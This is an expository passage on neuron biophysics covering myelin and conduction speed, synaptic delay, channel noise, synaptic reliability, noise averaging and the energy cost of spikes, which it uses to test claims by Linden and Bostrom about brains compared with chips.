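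Despite their drawbacks, many animals have a few giant axons for responses on which their lives depend. Hartline and Colman list giant axons in the withdrawal reflex of tube worms, the tail flip of crayfish, the startle reactions of insects and the escape turns of fish. Even fruit flies and tiny crustaceans called copepods have them, though they save very little time over such short distances. A small animal's predators are often small and close too, so a fraction of a millisecond may matter.

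### What myelin changes

Myelin speeds conduction mainly by lowering the axon's capacitance. Each layer of myelin adds two membranes, and stacked membranes behave like capacitors in series. Twenty membranes need about a twentieth of the charge that one needs for the same change in voltage. Current from an active node can therefore charge the insulated stretch quickly and reach the next node with little loss.

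This also changes the scaling law. Thicker axons have proportionately thicker myelin, with the inner diameter staying at about 0.7 of the outer. As the fibre widens, the circumference grows but so does the thickness of the insulation, and the two effects cancel, leaving the capacitance of each millimetre unchanged. The axial resistance still falls as 1/d². The same reasoning as before now gives

v ∝ d (with myelin)

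*Action potential propagation and synchronisation in myelinated axons* notes that the distance between nodes also grows with diameter, while the length of a node does not, so conduction speed in thin fibres departs slightly from a linear relationship with diameter. To conduct ten times faster, a myelinated axon has to be only ten times wider, which makes its cross-section 100 times larger.

Adding myelin to a bare axon takes less space than widening it to reach the same speed. At an inner-to-outer diameter ratio of 0.7, myelin roughly doubles the cross-section, and Hartline and Colman estimate that it makes a fibre of a few micrometres or more at least ten times faster. The simulation study uses a speed of about 4.3 metres a second for each micrometre of a myelinated fibre's diameter. At that rate, a fibre 5 micrometres thick would conduct slightly faster than the squid's giant axon, with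 about a ten-thousandth of the cross-section.

Very thin axons gain less from myelin. According to Zalc (2016), myelin is worthwhile above a diameter of about 1 micrometre. Many axons in mammals have no myelin, even on long routes. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* reports that around 30 per cent of fibres are unmyelinated in parts of the corpus callosum, which connects the two halves of the brain, in species as different as rats and cats.

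Macmillan's *Action potentials jump along myelinated axons* explains that a spike's electric field spreads almost instantly to the next node, whereas channels take longer to open. Textbooks often describe the spike as jumping from node to node, which can mislead because many nodes are active at once. The study of cortical white matter cites a speed of about 50 metres a second for cat nerve fibres 10 micrometres thick. At that speed, a one-millisecond spike extends over 5 centimetres of fibre. Nodes in a fibre of this size are about a millimetre apart, so some 50 nodes are at different stages of the same spike.

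Cohen, Popovic and colleagues (2020), in *Saltatory Conduction along Myelinated Axons Involves a Periaxonal Nanocircuit*, found that the myelin insulation also leaks. They recorded simultaneously from the cell body and axon of rat cortical neurons and fitted electrical models to the recordings. A model with a thin layer of conducting fluid between the axon and the myelin could reproduce the recordings, but one with myelin directly on the axon could not. The model with the fluid layer also predicted about 15 layers of myelin, close to the 14 the team counted with an electron microscope. The fluid layer was 12 nanometres wide.

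Current can flow along the gap between the axon and its myelin and escape at the myelin's edges. Charging the axon's membrane under the myelin also takes time and current. Using a voltage-sensitive dye, Cohen and colleagues saw spikes at the nodes arrive about a tenth of a millisecond before those under the neighbouring myelin. In their model, narrowing the gap to 1 nanometre made the spike travel faster, and widening the gap to 1 micrometre made the spike as slow as in an axon without myelin. Adding myelin layers beyond about 16 added little speed.

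By this measure, mammalian axons conduct more slowly than their thickness and myelin would allow. But an electrical model can't show whether the gap between the axon and its myelin has other uses. Zalc describes evidence that the cells that make myelin also feed the axon, and nutrients passing between them would have to cross this gap.

### The fastest known axon

Some shrimp of the family Penaeidae have a far wider gap under their myelin and the fastest axons on record. Xu and Terakawa (1999), in *Fenestration nodes and the wide submyelinic space*, report speeds of 90 to 210 metres a second for the giant fibres of one species, depending on the animal's size. The usual figure for the fastest vertebrate axons is 100 to 120 metres a second.

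The axon in such a fibre is often only an eighth to a tenth as wide as its myelin tube. A gel with very low electrical resistance fills most of the space between them. Current passes from the axon into this wide column of gel, which carries it forward, so the fibre behaves electrically as though a giant axon filled the whole tube. The spike measured about 75 millivolts inside the axon and 65 in the gel, so the voltage across the axon's membrane changed very little between nodes.

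A wide gap between the axon and its myelin speeds up conduction in the shrimp's fibres but would slow it in a rat's, probably because the shrimp's myelin is better sealed. Its edges close tightly against the axon at each node and keep the current inside the myelin tube, while the rat's seals let some of it leak out.

The shrimp's sodium channels are also unusually quick. At about 20 °C, the sodium current in the fastest recording took 100 microseconds to peak, compared with roughly 150 in frog nerve and 180 in rabbit nerve. Nodes are up to 12 millimetres apart, so a spike has to be regenerated at only a few points. Most of these features are refinements of ordinary parts, and the shrimp's speed still requires a thick fibre, about 120 micrometres across for one that exceeds 200 metres a second. Xu and Terakawa quote an estimate that a mammalian fibre 100 micrometres thick would reach 600 metres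 a second at body temperature. No mammal has a fibre that thick, and the linear relation between diameter and speed may well fail at five times the diameter of the thickest ordinary fibres.

### How myelin arose, and what it was for

Hartline and Colman conclude that myelin arose separately in vertebrates, segmented worms and crustaceans, while *Evolution of pre-myelinate rapid conduction* counts four independent origins. The details of the myelin coats support convergence, the independent evolution of the same solution in separate lineages. Vertebrate myelin winds around the axon in a spiral. In shrimp, each layer is a single ring whose ends meet at a seam, and copepods have rings with no visible seam. Yet the ratio of inner to outer diameter is 0.69 in one shrimp species and 0.70 in the rat axons that Cohen and colleagues examined.

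The list of animals with myelin may also include insects. Hartline and Colman knew of no myelin in insects, but *Glial-dependent clustering of voltage-gated ion channels in Drosophila precedes myelin formation* has since described its formation in fruit flies. Some of myelin's components may also have existed before different lineages evolved myelin separately, because vertebrates and invertebrates share genes from one family of myelin proteins.

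Among living vertebrates, lampreys and hagfish have no myelin, so it probably appeared in early jawed fish after their ancestors split from those groups. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Oligodendrogenesis in Evolution, Development and Adulthood*, describe how a stretch of genetic material from an ancient retrovirus helps mammals, amphibians and fish make one of the main myelin proteins. Comparisons of the viral sequence suggest that these groups may have acquired it separately.

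Even an incomplete myelin sheath could have been useful. Hartline and Colman cite a prediction that a single layer of membrane, sealed at random over half an axon's surface, would raise conduction speed by about 20 per cent. Selection could then have favoured each additional layer. They call this account speculative because no living group is known to have an intermediate form.

Myelin saves energy as well as time, because far fewer ions cross the membrane and the pumps have fewer to return. Hartline and Colman estimate that it cuts the energy needed to restore the ions several hundredfold. Biologists disagree about which benefit came first. Stiefel, Torben-Nielsen and Coggan (2013), in *Proposed evolutionary changes in the role of myelin*, suggest that saving energy was the main benefit in early fish. On their hypothesis, speed became the main benefit only about 250 million years ago, when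 predators in the sea became more numerous and more mobile.

Stiefel and colleagues tested whether speed and energy efficiency conflict by using a computer to search for the best combinations of axon thickness, node spacing, channel density and other properties. The fastest axons it found reached 130 metres a second, while the most energy-efficient reached 55 and used about a third as much energy. The size of the saving depends partly on the minimum channel densities that the team allowed. Their hypothesis also predicts that lineages that separated before the change should have evolved different compromises between speed and energy use, but they found too few measurements, especially from fish, to check this.

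The crustacean evidence favours speed as the reason myelin evolved. Crabs and lobsters, which live on the sea floor, lack myelin, and most large copepods without it spend the day in dim water, where predators that hunt by sight are less of a threat. This does not settle why myelin evolved in fish. Even the most energy-efficient axon in the simulation was far faster than one without myelin, so early myelin would have both increased speed and saved energy, and it may be impossible to tell which mattered more.

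### Crossing a brain

The table shows how long a spike takes to travel 10 centimetres along axons with different conduction speeds. The fibre diameters are calculated from the simulation study's constants.

| Type of fibre | Approximate diameter | Speed | Time to travel 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 1.1 micrometres | 0.5 m/s | 200 ms |
| Thin, with myelin | 1.2 micrometres | 5 m/s | 20 ms |
| Thick, with myelin | 23 micrometres | 100 m/s | 1 ms |

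A delay of 200 milliseconds would be far too long for a signal that had to cross the brain several times before the animal could act. Adding myelin to a thin axon achieves most of the reduction, cutting the delay to 20 milliseconds. Reducing it further to one millisecond takes a fibre with nearly 400 times the cross-section, and the brain has room for only a small number of these.

Cortical fibres aren't that thick. The study of cortical white matter found none thicker than 9 micrometres in the human brains it examined, and it cites a top speed of 27 metres a second for cortical axons in monkeys. At that speed, a spike would take five or six milliseconds to travel the length of the longest human cortical fibres, which is about 15 centimetres.

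The same study cites an earlier conclusion that the thickest cortical axons are wider in species with larger brains, which keeps the shortest crossing time between 1 and 5 milliseconds. Its own measurements suggest that humans may fit this pattern. Evolution seems to have offset much of the delay from a larger brain by thickening axons, at least on the fastest routes. *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons* finds that fibres linking nearby areas are thinner and have less myelin than those linking distant ones. Thick axons are therefore more common on long routes, where they save the most time.

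The University of Hawaii's *Myelin Advantages* estimates that a brain without myelin would have to be more than 100 times larger in each dimension to keep the same travel time between its two halves. The number is so large because thicker axons make the brain bigger, which lengthens the routes, and longer routes require faster and therefore even thicker axons.

Spikes can also be slow over short distances. In a thin axon that conducts at 0.35 metres a second, a spike takes nearly 3 milliseconds to reach a neuron a millimetre away. That is half the time a spike would take to cross the whole brain along the fastest cortical axons. Channel noise also makes arrival times in such thin axons vary at random.

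### Crossing a synapse

The delay at a chemical synapse is the time between a spike's arrival and the start of a current in the next cell. Below are approximate values for a fast synapse near body temperature.

| Step | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Calcium channels open and calcium enters | 0.1–0.3 ms |
| Calcium causes a packet of transmitter to empty into the gap | 0.05–0.2 ms |
| Transmitter diffuses across a gap of 20 nanometres | 0.001 ms or less |
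| Receptor channels open in the receiving cell | 0.1–0.3 ms |

A signal takes between a quarter of a millisecond and just under one millisecond to cross a chemical synapse. Diffusion across the gap takes almost no time because the gap is so narrow. Nearly all the delay comes from proteins changing shape, as it does when a channel produces a spike.

The receiving cell then has to charge its membrane to threshold, which can take much longer than crossing the synapse. The human fast-spiking cells described earlier had a membrane time constant of about 10 milliseconds. A neuron may take several milliseconds to fire if its input is weak or arrives in small pieces from many cells.

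Hearing shows how much cells can shorten these steps. The brainstem locates a sound by comparing when it reaches each ear. Keine and Englitz (2025), in *Cellular and synaptic specializations for sub-millisecond precision in the mammalian auditory brainstem*, report that this system can detect a difference of 10 microseconds, about a hundredth of the duration of an ordinary spike.

The fibres from the ear form huge terminals called endbulbs on their target cells, each with 150 to 2,000 release sites. The spikes there last only 200 to 300 microseconds at half their height, so calcium enters in a short burst. The calcium channels sit very close to the packets of transmitter, so the calcium has little distance to travel and the packets empty almost together. With so many sites releasing at once, the current in the receiving cell is large and rises quickly.

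Further along, the cells that compare inputs have exceptionally fast membranes. Those that compare timing between the ears have time constants of 0.3 to 0.5 milliseconds. Octopus cells, which detect when many fibres from one ear fire together, have a time constant of about 0.2 milliseconds, roughly one-fiftieth that of the human cortical cells. Octopus cells are this fast because they keep many channels open, which lowers their resistance to below 10 million ohms, compared with 190 million in the cortical cells. As a result, they need at least 19 times as much steady current for the same change in voltage.

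The brain can achieve a precision of 10 microseconds with synapses that take half a millisecond to act, provided that each synapse takes nearly the same time on each occasion. Keine and Englitz argue that the brain has to make these comparisons at its first few stations because it can't preserve such fine timing for long. The auditory brainstem is a better example of consistency than of speed, though its short spikes and fast membranes improve both.

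### Synapses without a chemical step

Some neurons avoid most of the synaptic delay by connecting directly. At an electrical synapse, protein tubes join the insides of two cells, and current flows from one to the other. The second cell's voltage begins to change almost immediately because no calcium has to enter and no transmitter has to be released, though the membrane still has to charge. Electrical synapses are part of the crayfish's tail-flip circuit, and they help many inhibitory neurons in the mammalian cortex fire together.

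Electrical synapses are less flexible than chemical ones. A chemical synapse can inhibit the next cell by releasing a transmitter that opens different channels, whereas a spike passing through an electrical synapse mainly pushes the next cell towards firing. A chemical synapse can also amplify a signal, because a small amount of transmitter opens channels that draw on the receiving cell's stored energy. An electrical synapse can only pass on the current that arrives, so a small neuron has trouble driving a large one. Most electrical synapses also conduct in both directions, which makes it hard to keep a circuit's output from disturbing its input.

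Electrical and chemical synapses can both change in strength, but chemical ones have many more ways of doing so, and learning depends on them. Animals had the faster electrical synapses available but kept using chemical ones for most connections. The greater usefulness of chemical synapses therefore explains the delay at synapses better than the lack of a faster mechanism does.

### How large a brain could be

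Bostrom's limit on brain size, in the passage that AI Impacts reprinted, depends directly on axon speed. If a signal travelling at speed v and its reply must fit into a time T, the largest permitted sphere has a diameter of vT/2 and a volume of

V = (π/6)(vT/2)³

With Bostrom's values of 120 metres a second and 10 milliseconds, the volume is 0.113 cubic metres, or 113 litres. The volume depends on the cube of the speed, so choosing an axon that conducts half as fast reduces it to an eighth.

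| Axon speed | Largest diameter | Largest volume |
|---|---|---|
| 210 m/s (shrimp giant fibre) | 1.05 m | 606 litres |
| 120 m/s (Bostrom's figure) | 60 cm | 113 litres |
| 27 m/s (fastest cited for monkey cortex) | 13.5 cm | 1.3 litres |
| 5 m/s (thin fibre with myelin) | 2.5 cm | 8 millilitres |
| 0.5 m/s (thin bare fibre) | 2.5 mm | 0.008 millilitres |

At a conduction speed of 27 metres a second, the maximum volume is about that of a human brain. The match is partly luck, since 10 milliseconds is an arbitrary choice and allowing 20 would make the volume eight times larger. Still, Bostrom's figure suggests that the brain could be a hundred times larger, whereas the axons that actually connect the cortex leave little or no room for growth under the same rule. Synapses reduce the maximum volume further, by 27 per cent if the signal and the reply each spend half a millisecond at one synapse.

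Bostrom's electronic system has a volume of 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, equal to that of a sphere about 1,050 kilometres across. To cross that sphere in 5 milliseconds, a signal must travel at 2.1 × 10⁸ metres a second, which is about 70 per cent of the speed of light in empty space and close to its speed in glass fibre. His text quotes the full 3 × 10⁸ metres a second, which would give a volume nearly three times larger, so his volume is a conservative figure.

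His two volumes differ by eighteen orders of magnitude because the speed ratio, about 1.75 million, is cubed. For latency over a given distance, the relevant number is the ratio itself. This ratio covers only the time signals spend in transit, and chips also have delays in wires and memory.

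## Channel noise, unreliable synapses and the smallest workable axon

Linden calls neurons unreliable as well as slow, and Bostrom also criticizes their unreliability. Both have a point, since ion channels and synapses behave partly at random. Averaging over many channels, synapses or neurons removes much of this randomness, but the extra components take up space, and the thinnest axons don't have room for many channels.

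### Counting open channels

Channel noise is random variation in membrane current caused by the random opening and closing of individual ion channels. Its size follows from a short calculation. Take a patch of membrane with N identical channels, each open with probability p whatever the others are doing, and count an open channel as 1 and a closed one as 0. The average for one channel is p. The average of its square is also p, because 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, so its variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). The variances of independent quantities add, which gives for the whole patch

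mean number open = Np

variance = Np(1 − p)

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Dividing it by the mean gives

relative noise = √((1 − p)/(Np))

*Channel noise in neurons* (White, Rubinstein and Kay, 2000) shows that the formula also holds for the current, because every open channel carries the same current at a given voltage. If p is 0.1, a patch with 10,000 channels has 1,000 open, give or take 30, so its relative noise is 3 per cent. A patch with 100 channels has 10 open, give or take 3, so its relative noise is 30 per cent.

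To halve the relative noise, a cell needs four times as many channels. The noise also depends heavily on p. Near the resting voltage, where small differences decide whether a spike starts, very few sodium channels are open. If p is only 0.001, the patch with 10,000 channels has about 10 open and its relative noise is 32 per cent. Chance openings also raise the voltage, which makes further openings more likely. White and colleagues use these facts to explain why simulations show effects of channel noise even in membranes with more than 10,000 channels.

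Physiologists saw the effect decades before anyone recorded from a single channel. In the 1930s Pecher gave nerve fibres brief pulses of current and found no exact threshold. As he made the pulses stronger, the chance of a spike rose gradually from zero to one. Sigworth later showed experimentally that channel noise is large enough to account for this.

### Why the thinnest axons are the noisiest

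In a bare axon of diameter d, the stretch of membrane that a local current can affect has a length proportional to √d, for the same reason that conduction speed is. The membrane area of each millimetre is proportional to d. If channels are equally dense in thick and thin axons, the number within reach of the current is therefore proportional to d × √d, or d^(3/2). Relative noise falls as 1/√N, so

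relative noise ∝ d^(−3/4)

In *Axonal Noise as a Source of Synaptic Variability*, Neishabouri and Faisal (2014) simulated spikes using four different models of an axon. They found that noise in the height and width of the spikes increases as the axon gets thinner, following a power law in which an axon a tenth as thick is 5.6 times as noisy.

Each channel also has more effect in a thin axon, because its input resistance is higher, so a given current changes its voltage more. One open sodium channel passes about 2 picoamperes near the resting voltage. In the human fast-spiking cells that Wang and colleagues recorded, whose resistance averaged 190 million ohms, that current would raise the voltage by less than half a millivolt. To raise it by 15 millivolts, enough to reach threshold, the resistance would have to be about 7 billion ohms.

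A single open ion channel has a resistance of about 50 billion ohms. *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* (Faisal and Laughlin, 2007) points out that an axon less than 0.5 micrometres thick has an input resistance within a factor of ten of that. One channel can therefore start a spike by itself if it stays open long enough to charge the membrane. Most openings are too short, but an axon has many channels constantly opening at random, so some openings will last long enough.

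In an earlier conference abstract, *Channel noise limits the minimum diameter of axons* (2002), Faisal and Laughlin simulated millimetre-long axons with squid ion channels. In axons thinner than 0.1 micrometres, single channels triggered more than five spurious spikes a second. Doubling or halving the channel density made little difference.

Faisal, White and Laughlin developed the argument in *Ion-channel noise places limits on the miniaturization of the brain's wiring* (2005). According to a passage quoted in *Diameter of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear*, an entry in the BioNumbers database of biological measurements, spurious spikes become more frequent than one every 50 seconds when axons are thinner than 0.15 to 0.3 micrometres, depending on the type of axon. Their rate rises exponentially as the axon gets thinner still, and below about 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres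 they are so common that the axon is useless for communication.

The thinnest real axons are close to the limit predicted from channel noise. Perge, Niven and colleagues (2012), in *Why Do Axons Differ in Caliber?*, give a range of roughly 0.1 to 10 micrometres for axon diameters in the central nervous system. Faisal, White and Laughlin considered whether the match could be a coincidence, with the minimum set instead by the room an axon needs for its internal skeleton and supplies. They calculated that this essential machinery would fit into an axon 0.06 micrometres thick. If they are right, something other than lack of room keeps axons above 0.08 micrometres, and channel noise is the best candidate so far.

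Retuning an axon can hardly shift this limit. In 2007, Faisal and Laughlin varied channel density and conductance by 50 per cent in either direction, and also varied membrane resistance and temperature. Thin axons remained noisy or stopped working. Squid and rodent channels gave similar results. Evolution therefore seems to have made axons about as thin as their channels permit, though an entirely different way of sending signals might have a different limit.

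The space lost to channel noise is also fairly modest. An axon 0.1 micrometres thick has 2.8 times the cross-section of one 0.06 micrometres thick, so without the noise the thinnest wiring could be almost three times as dense. Most axons are thicker than the minimum and would gain less.

### What a thin axon does to its message

An axon above the minimum diameter works, but it may still distort the signals it carries. Many of the brain's axons are thin enough that this might happen. The cerebellum's parallel fibres (the axons of its granule cells) average 0.2 micrometres across, and the local axon branches of the cortex's pyramidal cells average 0.3.

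Faisal and Laughlin simulated an axon 0.2 micrometres thick with squid channels. They gave it the same 10-second input 60 times, varying only the random behaviour of its channels. About one spurious spike appeared each second. The timing of the real spikes varied from run to run, with a standard deviation (called jitter) of 0.38 milliseconds where they started and about 0.6 milliseconds after they had travelled 2 millimetres. If the jitter from starting and the jitter from travelling are independent, travelling contributed about 0.46 milliseconds.

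A spike's speed varies because it depends on the few sodium channels that open at its leading edge. The current there is small, so a few channels opening early or late changes how quickly the membrane ahead reaches threshold. Occasionally, several channels well ahead of the spike open together and bring their patch of membrane close to threshold. The spike then jumps several hundred micrometres to that patch and arrives a few milliseconds early.

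Across repeated runs, the arrival times of some spikes fell into separate groups several milliseconds apart. This never happened with single spikes sent down a resting axon. A channel has several closed states, and earlier spikes leave the channels distributed among them differently from run to run, so the next spike can be persistently fast or slow. Earlier simulations missed the effect because they treated the changes between closed states as deterministic.

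Faisal and Laughlin also measured the loss in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Each spike carried about 3.5 bits at the start of the axon and 2.6 bits after 2 millimetres, which is like going from 11 equally likely possibilities to 6. A receiving cell at that distance could not use coincidences between spikes finer than 2 or 3 milliseconds.

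Channel noise adds spikes and shifts their timing much more often than it deletes them. Even in the thinnest axons, fewer than 1 per cent of spikes failed to arrive. Once the voltage has passed threshold, a spike dies out only if a great many sodium channels stay shut together. If each channel had an even chance of staying shut, ten of them would all stay shut less than once in a thousand spikes.

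The effects faded as the axon got thicker, and Faisal and Laughlin considered axons above 0.5 micrometres reliable. Measurements of thick axons agree with them, showing jitter of only about a hundredth of a millisecond in myelinated cat and frog axons several micrometres thick. Experiments on isolated cells have confirmed that thin axons of pyramidal cells conduct spikes reliably. In intact tissue, the same types of cell sometimes lose spikes, but probably through mechanisms other than channel noise.

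The evidence for jitter of half a millisecond or more in thin bare axons comes mainly from simulations, because these axons are too thin for most recording methods. The simulations change an axon's diameter while keeping its other properties the same, which may not be how living axons vary. Brunner, Arszovszki and colleagues (2024), in *Axons compensate for biophysical constraints of variable size*, conclude that axons offset differences in their thickness, which makes their spikes more uniform. Some jitter is hard to avoid because a thin axon has few channels and they open at random, but the amount in a living brain is less certain than the simulated figures suggest.

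Cell bodies also have a noise limit, at a diameter of about 3 micrometres. Sengupta, Faisal and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding*, simulated round cells of different sizes firing 50 spikes a second. Spikes from a cell 2 micrometres across carried 1.5 bits each, compared with 3.5 bits for a cell 8 micrometres across. But the larger cell uses more energy per bit, so a less noisy neuron isn't necessarily better.

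### Synapses that usually fail

Linden's figure of one release for every three spikes is reasonable for small synapses in the brain, but the probability of release varies widely. Rosenmund, Clements and Westbrook (1993) measured it in cultured neurons from the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for memory. They used a drug that enters one type of receptor channel when it opens and blocks it permanently. Each release therefore weakens later responses, and the response fades soonest at the synapses that release most often. Among the terminals of a single axon, the probability of release ranged from 0.09 to 0.54, and most terminals were near the lower end.

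The effect of a successful release also varies. Each packet holds roughly 2,000 transmitter molecules, but the number differs. The packet can open at different places in the gap, some farther from the receptors, and this alone makes the response vary by about 37 per cent. Random diffusion adds another 16 per cent.

Some of the variation that experimenters attribute to synapses may arise in the axon. The width of an arriving spike helps determine how much calcium enters the terminal, and so how much transmitter it releases. In a simulated axon 0.2 micrometres thick, Neishabouri and Faisal found that spike width averaged 0.7 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 0.04 milliseconds. From this and similar variation in spike height, they calculated that channel noise in the axon could explain half the variability of responses at synapses in the cerebellum.

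None of this makes chemical synapses unreliable in general. If a connection has n release sites that act independently, and each releases with probability p, the chance that nothing at all comes out is

P(failure) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If each site releases with probability p = 0.3, a synapse with one site fails 70 per cent of the time, and a connection with ten sites fails less than 3 per cent of the time. The endbulbs in the auditory brainstem have at least 150 sites, so even if each site released only one time in ten, the whole terminal would fail about once in 7 million spikes. Junctions between motor nerves and muscles are also very dependable, because each spike releases far more packets than the muscle fibre needs to respond.

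Animals have reliable chemical synapses that use the same basic machinery as the unreliable ones. The small synapses of the cortex often fail because they have very few release sites, frequently only one, and a low probability of release at each. Linden's one-in-three figure is accurate enough for these synapses, but it's poor evidence that evolution was limited to unreliable components.

Limited space partly explains why synapses keep a low probability of release. A cortical neuron receives thousands of synapses, and there would be no room for thousands of endbulbs. A low probability also allows learning to strengthen a synapse by raising its release probability, for example from 0.2 to 0.4, which is impossible if the synapse always releases. Finally, every packet takes energy, which may be wasted if the receiving cell doesn't need the packet.

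A synapse that often fails can also respond selectively to bursts. At p = 0.2, a lone spike has a 20 per cent chance of releasing transmitter, while a burst of four has a 59 per cent chance of releasing it at least once. At many synapses the burst's chance is higher still, because calcium left over from one spike makes release more likely at the next. Such a synapse would also filter out four out of five of the lone spurious spikes that channel noise produces in a thin axon. Experiments have firmly established that release probability changes with experience and recent activity. It is much harder to show that synapses evolved to fail for any of these reasons, and the shortage of space might be enough to explain the failures on its own.

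### How precisely a neuron can fire

Cortical neurons in living animals fire very irregularly. When researchers show an animal the same stimulus several times, the variance of a neuron's spike count is often as large as its mean, as it would be if the spikes came at random. This irregularity may come from efficient coding rather than noisy parts, because an efficient code has no predictable pattern, so its signals look random to anyone who doesn't know what they stand for.

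Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, separated the two possibilities by fully controlling a neuron's input. In slices of rat cortex, they blocked the main types of synapse with drugs and injected the same current into a single cell up to 25 times. If the cell itself were very noisy, its spikes would come at different times on each repeat.

When Mainen and Sejnowski injected a steady current into neurons for 0.9 seconds, spike timing became less consistent across repeated trials. The standard deviation grew from 0.62 milliseconds for the first spike to 31 milliseconds for the last. They then used a current that fluctuated rapidly, roughly as the combined input from many synapses does. With this current, all ten cells could produce responses in which nearly every spike, to the end of the recording, fell into a cluster with a standard deviation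 of less than a millisecond.

The same cell can be precise or imprecise because of how its voltage approaches threshold. A small random error in the voltage, σ(V), shifts the time of the spike by roughly

σ(t) = σ(V) / (rate at which the voltage rises)

With an error of 0.2 mV, a spike's timing varies by about 2 milliseconds when the voltage rises at 0.1 mV per millisecond, but by only 0.2 milliseconds when it rises at 1 mV per millisecond. Under a steady current, the timing errors accumulate because each spike is timed from the one before. A fluctuating input corrects them because its next sharp rise triggers a spike at nearly the same moment each time the input is repeated.

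Mainen and Sejnowski's experiment is strong evidence that cortical cells add little noise of their own when they start a spike. It covers only that step, because the current went straight into the cell body and no signal had to cross a synapse or travel down a thin axon before the measurement. They say that unreliable synapses could spoil the timing.

Singh and Levy (2017), in *A consensus layer V pyramidal neuron can sustain interpulse-interval coding*, compared the sources of variation in a detailed model of a large cortical neuron. With a steady current, the random behavior of sodium channels made the time to the first spike vary by about 0.15 milliseconds. With randomly timed synaptic inputs that produced a spike after a similar delay, it varied by 1.1 milliseconds. Across the inputs they tried, synapses caused from 40 to more than 200 times as much variance as channels did. Thermal noise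 in the voltage was smaller still, at about 4 millionths of a volt.

Singh and Levy made the synaptic inputs arrive at random, but in a brain the arrival times depend on what other neurons are doing, so much of their variation may be signal. The result is therefore better evidence that channel noise is small in a big cell than that synaptic noise is large. Together with the slice experiments, it suggests that the unreliability Linden describes comes mostly from small synapses and perhaps from very thin axons, and only a little from the mechanism that starts a spike.

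### Averaging, and where it stops helping

A brain can reduce the remaining noise by averaging the outputs of neurons that carry the same signal. If N neurons have independent noise, each with standard deviation σ, the noise in their average is σ/√N, so averaging 100 neurons cuts the noise to a tenth. The ear does this at its first synapse, where each inner hair cell, which turns sound into an electrical signal, passes that signal to between 10 and 30 nerve fibres. If the fibres' noise is independent, averaging their signals makes the noise three to five times smaller.

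The square-root rule fails when neurons vary together. Let ρ be the correlation between the noise of any two of them, from 0 for independent noise to 1 for identical noise. The variance of their sum has N terms of σ² for the individual neurons and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ² for the pairs. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

Averaging N equally noisy neurons whose noise has a positive pairwise correlation ρ reduces the noise as much as averaging N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent neurons would. This effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, however large N becomes.

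| Neurons averaged | Effective number if ρ = 0 | Effective number if ρ = 0.01 | Effective number if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 99 | 10.0 |

With a correlation of 0.1, ten thousand neurons average out noise hardly better than a hundred, and neither group does better than ten independent neurons. Real correlations seem to fall on both sides of the level where this limit becomes serious. Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994) found an average of 0.12 between nearby neurons in a motion-sensitive part of the monkey's cortex, which would make even a large group equivalent to about eight independent neurons. Ecker and colleagues (2010) found only about 0.01 in the monkey's primary visual cortex, which would raise the limit to about a hundred.

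The limit is less severe when the brain can compare groups of neurons. If one group fires more for leftward motion, another fires more for rightward motion, and both share the same random fluctuations, subtracting one group's activity from the other's removes the fluctuations and keeps the difference that indicates direction. Correlated noise places a lasting limit on accuracy only when it changes the neurons' activity in the same way that a change in the signal would.

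Channels in different cells open independently, and so do release sites at different synapses, so averaging greatly reduces the noise from these parts. Correlated noise comes mainly from inputs that many neurons share, including any noise already in the light or sound reaching the senses. A brain made of perfectly reliable switches would also have correlated noise if it were wired the same way.

Bostrom is right that a brain may need several neurons where one reliable element would be enough. The number rises steeply with the precision the task requires, because halving independent noise takes four times as many neurons. Averaging one neuron's spikes over a longer time avoids the extra cells but adds latency.

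### Whether noise is any use

Some biologists think that noise is partly an advantage. The best-known proposal is stochastic resonance, in which a moderate amount of noise helps a system with a threshold detect a weak signal. A signal too weak to reach the threshold normally has no effect. A little noise sometimes pushes it over the threshold, most often at the signal's peaks, so the spikes begin to follow the signal. Too much noise triggers spikes all the time and hides the signal again.

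Experimenters have found the effect in the touch receptors of crayfish and the wind-sensing cells of crickets. It also affects human balance and the behaviour of paddlefish, which use electric fields to find prey. These experiments generally show that adding noise from outside can help. They don't show whether an animal's own channels supply about the right amount. A lower threshold might also have served the animal just as well.

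The evidence that channel noise itself plays a role is strongest in one type of cell in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. The voltage of these cells oscillates slowly between spikes. According to White and colleagues, part of the current responsible flows through only a few thousand sodium channels, few enough for their randomness to matter. Researchers tested this with dynamic clamp, in which a computer injects the current that a set of simulated channels would produce, with or without their noise. The cells needed the noise to oscillate normally. The experiment could not show whether the animal benefits from the oscillation.

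## The energy cost of spikes, and how brains compare with chips

Averaging away noise takes more neurons or more spikes, and both use energy. The human brain runs on about 20 watts. A large share goes to the pumps that push sodium back out of neurons, and the energy they use helps explain why most neurons fire rarely. It also lets us compare a brain's efficiency with a chip's.

### Counting sodium ions

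The pumps run on ATP, the molecule that carries energy to most of a cell's machinery, and use one ATP molecule for every three sodium ions they remove. Physiologists therefore estimate how much ATP a spike uses by counting the sodium ions that enter and dividing by three.

A spike needs at least enough sodium to charge the membrane. If C is the membrane's capacitance and ΔV is the height of the spike, the minimum charge is CΔV. Real spikes let in more, because some sodium channels are still open when the potassium channels begin to open. A sodium ion coming in then cancels a potassium ion going out. The exchange does nothing to the voltage, but the pumps still have to reverse it. If r is the ratio of the sodium that enters to the minimum, and e is the charge on one ion, then

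ATP per spike = r × CΔV / 3e

Ordinary membrane has a capacitance of about 1 microfarad per square centimetre, and a spike is about a tenth of a volt high. With no waste (r = 1), each square micrometre of membrane lets in about 6,200 sodium ions per spike, and removing them takes about 2,100 ATP molecules.

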